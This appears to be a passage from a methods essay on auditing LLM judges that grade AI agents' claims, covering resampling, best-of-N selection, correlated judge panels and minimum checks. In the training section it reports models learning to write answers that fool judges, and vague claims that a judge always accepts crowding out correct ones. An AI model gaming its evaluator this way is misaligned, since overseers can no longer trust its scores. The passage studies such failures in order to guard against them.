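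*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports the same pattern with computer programs. The researchers had models write programs until one passed a benchmark's tests, then ran the passing programs on a much larger set of tests. Those from weaker models failed the larger set more often. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's passing attempts, no number of retries will let the weak model catch up.

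Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to wrong programs that passed the check. Even when extra attempts carried no penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Problems that remain unsolved after several attempts tend to be hard, so a program that passes only on a later attempt is more likely to be wrong. The models are old, but the argument doesn't depend on which models write the programs.

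The simplest fix is to count one guess per game, such as the one the agent marks as final. An evaluator who still wants to count any guess can run a held-out test on the first accepted guess in each game, which takes at most 80 tests for 80 games.

### Choosing the claim the judge likes best

If an agent writes four candidate rules for the same environment, the evaluator might keep the one the judge scores highest. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this kind of selection on answers to chatbot prompts. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with stored reference scores.

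Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores had a moderate correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. But picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest gave only 21% of the possible improvement over a random pick. GPT-5 chose the best answer 32% of the time, compared with 25% for chance. The reference scores are only a proxy for quality, so noise in them may account for part of the shortfall.

Most of the variation in both GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was between prompts. Some prompts had worse answers overall, and the two sets of scores tended to agree on which ones. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between the two sets was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs of answers tied.

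A judge can score well overall even if its verdict depends only on which rule a claim is about. Suppose 90 of 100 claims about "all even" are correct, but only 10 of 100 claims about "mixed signs" are. A judge that accepts every claim about the first rule and rejects every claim about the second is right 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80. But it can't help anyone choose between two claims about the same rule, because it gives both the same verdict.

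Including easy cases in an audit makes the judge look even better. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the possible improvement rose from 21% to 67%, even though GPT-5 was no better at telling similar answers apart. Wild guesses have the same effect in an audit of learning claims, so an evaluator who plans to select among claims should audit the judge on near misses of the same rule.

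A stronger judge helps a good deal. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 achieved 69% of the possible improvement and Llama-3.3-70B achieved 19%. With two answers to choose from, GPT-5 achieved 21% when it scored each answer separately and 61% when it was asked which was better. With four answers and a fixed budget, comparing answers in pairs did worse than scoring them separately.

An evaluator who picks the agent the judge scores highest can also pick the wrong one, since that agent may be the one whose mistakes the judge is worst at spotting. The evaluator should therefore test the chosen agent again with a check that wasn't used to choose it.

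### Training on the judge's verdicts

Training on verdicts repeats this selection many times. The agent makes claims, the judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. Suppose that in each round the agent produces each kind of claim in proportion to how many of that kind the judge accepted in the previous round. At first, 30% of the agent's claims are correct and 1% are vague in a way that the judge always accepts. If the judge accepts 95% of correct claims in every round, the vague claims outnumber the correct ones after 67 rounds, even though they would have been easy to miss in an audit before training.

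In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model as the reference judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. They then used the smaller judges to train other models to follow general instructions. When a smaller judge scored responses without reasoning first, the trained model's scores from that judge kept rising, but its scores from the reference judge began to fall.

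Models trained with small judges that reasoned before scoring learned to write answers that misled the reference judge too. Their high scores from the reference judge made the small judges seem to solve the problem until the researchers read the answers. The answers also misled a different judge on a public benchmark, where a small, old model beat a much stronger one in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. A high score from a second judge is therefore weak evidence that training has worked.

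Audits before training didn't predict these results. After Liu and colleagues trained the small judges, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges differed much less in how well they agreed with the reference judge, but they still had very different effects on the models they were used to train.

After training, the judge needs a new calibration set. At least one check should also be kept out of training, preferably a set of trials in the environment.

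### Adding more judges

Another common remedy is to take a majority vote. Yang and colleagues, who also ran the order and padding tests on LLMBar, tried this by asking the same judge several times with some randomness. Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

They explain such small changes with a model of dependent votes. Each item has its own probability q that a vote on it will be correct, and q varies between items according to a beta distribution:

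$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

Here p is the judge's average accuracy, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two votes on the same item. As ρ approaches 0, q becomes the same for every item and the votes become independent. When ρ is close to 1, q is near 0 or 1 for almost every item, so the votes nearly always agree and extra votes add almost nothing.

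The estimated ρ was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. On LLMBar, the model's predictions of jury accuracy were typically off by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 points for predictions that assumed independence. Yang and colleagues estimated ρ from the same votes they were predicting, so some of this accuracy is unsurprising.

Hossain and colleagues found that the average correlation within a panel was 0.21 for ten judges built from five open-weight models, and 0.56 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These correlations come from choices between two responses, so they might differ for verdicts on single claims. The next table applies the beta model to three judges that each accept 10% of wrong claims.

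| Error correlation | Judges with roughly this correlation | Majority accepts a wrong claim | All three accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fully independent judges | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | open-weight models | 6.2% | 1.1% |
| 0.56 | three frontier models from different companies | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| 0.7 | one MiniMax model, asked three times | 9.6% | 6.1% |
| 1 | three identical judges | 10% | 10% |

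At a correlation of 0.56, a majority vote hardly helps. Requiring all three judges to accept still removes more than half of the false acceptances, but it also rejects somewhat more correct claims. If each judge alone rejects 5% of correct claims, with the same correlation, the panel rejects about 8%.

A formula from survey statistics converts n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

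$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families. Each judge decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the figure above about 2.6.

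The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. In a simulation with independent judges, the panel was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. People disagreed about many of these items, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

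Making a panel more varied doesn't always make it more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, but a panel of three frontier judges was right 93.3%.

Correlated votes can also make a difference between two agents look more certain than it is. Ten verdicts on each of 100 claims amount to fewer than 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, a difference was statistically significant when they treated every vote as independent but not when they counted each item once.

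Adding a different kind of check usually removes more errors than adding another judge. If two judges with a correlation of 0.56 each accept 10% of wrong claims, both will accept about 6%. If the second check is instead a held-out test that also passes 10% of wrong claims, but with errors unrelated to the judge's, only 1% will pass both. In practice the errors are probably related unless the test includes cases chosen to expose near misses, which can fool a judge and also pass random trials.

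### When a judge alone can be enough

Human graders make mistakes too, and on some tasks a judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. When Huang and colleagues had a judge decide whether submitted formulas were valid, its kappa with the experts' combined label was 0.82, while kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. On a set of technical questions, Yang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.62 for the best judge and 0.56 for people. On another dataset, the kappa was 0.75 for the judge and 0.92 for people.

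People can also be a poor standard when the question is vague. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators rated the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning from 1 to 5, and their agreement had an alpha of only 0.09. Three model judges agreed with one another much more, with an alpha of 0.41, but their scores correlated only weakly with the annotators' average (0.16 to 0.33). We can't tell from these results whether the judges were right, because judges can agree and still be wrong, and the average of three conflicting ratings is unreliable. When asked only whether a step of the reasoning was present, the same annotators disagreed in just 11 of 240 cases.

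Deciding whether a short rule matches a written reference is much more like the second question. In the fire-safety study by Chae and colleagues, two human raters agreed with a kappa of 0.88. Almost 99% of the answers that the judge accepted were correct, though most of the answers it was given were correct.

A judge alone can be enough if the rule is short, the reference is exact and the audit contains plenty of near misses. The evaluator should also count only one claim per game and avoid using the verdicts for selection or training. A human judge would require these two precautions as well, since a person's false acceptances would accumulate in the same way.

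### The least set of checks

No study has tested the combinations below as a whole, so they are a starting point and not an established standard.

| Situation | Least set of checks | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator knows the true rule | Take one final claim per game. Compare the two rules as programs if possible. Otherwise, use a judge that has the exact definition and has passed an audit with many near misses. | The agent stated the rule for the named domain. For a judge's verdicts, this is a statement about the corrected share of claims, not about any single one. |
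| The evaluator can rerun the environment but doesn't know the rule | Fix the rule's predictions in advance, then run new trials, including cases where plausible rivals predict something else. | The rule predicted the new cases correctly. If it passes 300 random trials, its error rate on similar cases is probably below 1%. |
| The evaluator has only a log | Check every trial with code. Have a judge or a person suggest rival rules, and use code to find out whether the log rules them out. | The rule fits the record better than the listed rivals. If the log can't separate them, the rule is only consistent with the record. |
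| The verdicts select or train agents | Use the checks for whichever row above applies, then test the chosen or trained agent again with a check that played no part in selection or training. | The agent's success extends beyond the judge that selected or trained it. |
| A wrong rule could cause serious harm | Run new trials under the conditions of use, with dangerous cases in simulation. Have someone independent review the claim and the results. Let the judge reject claims but never approve one by itself. | The rule held under the conditions tested. Conditions that nobody tested remain unknown. |
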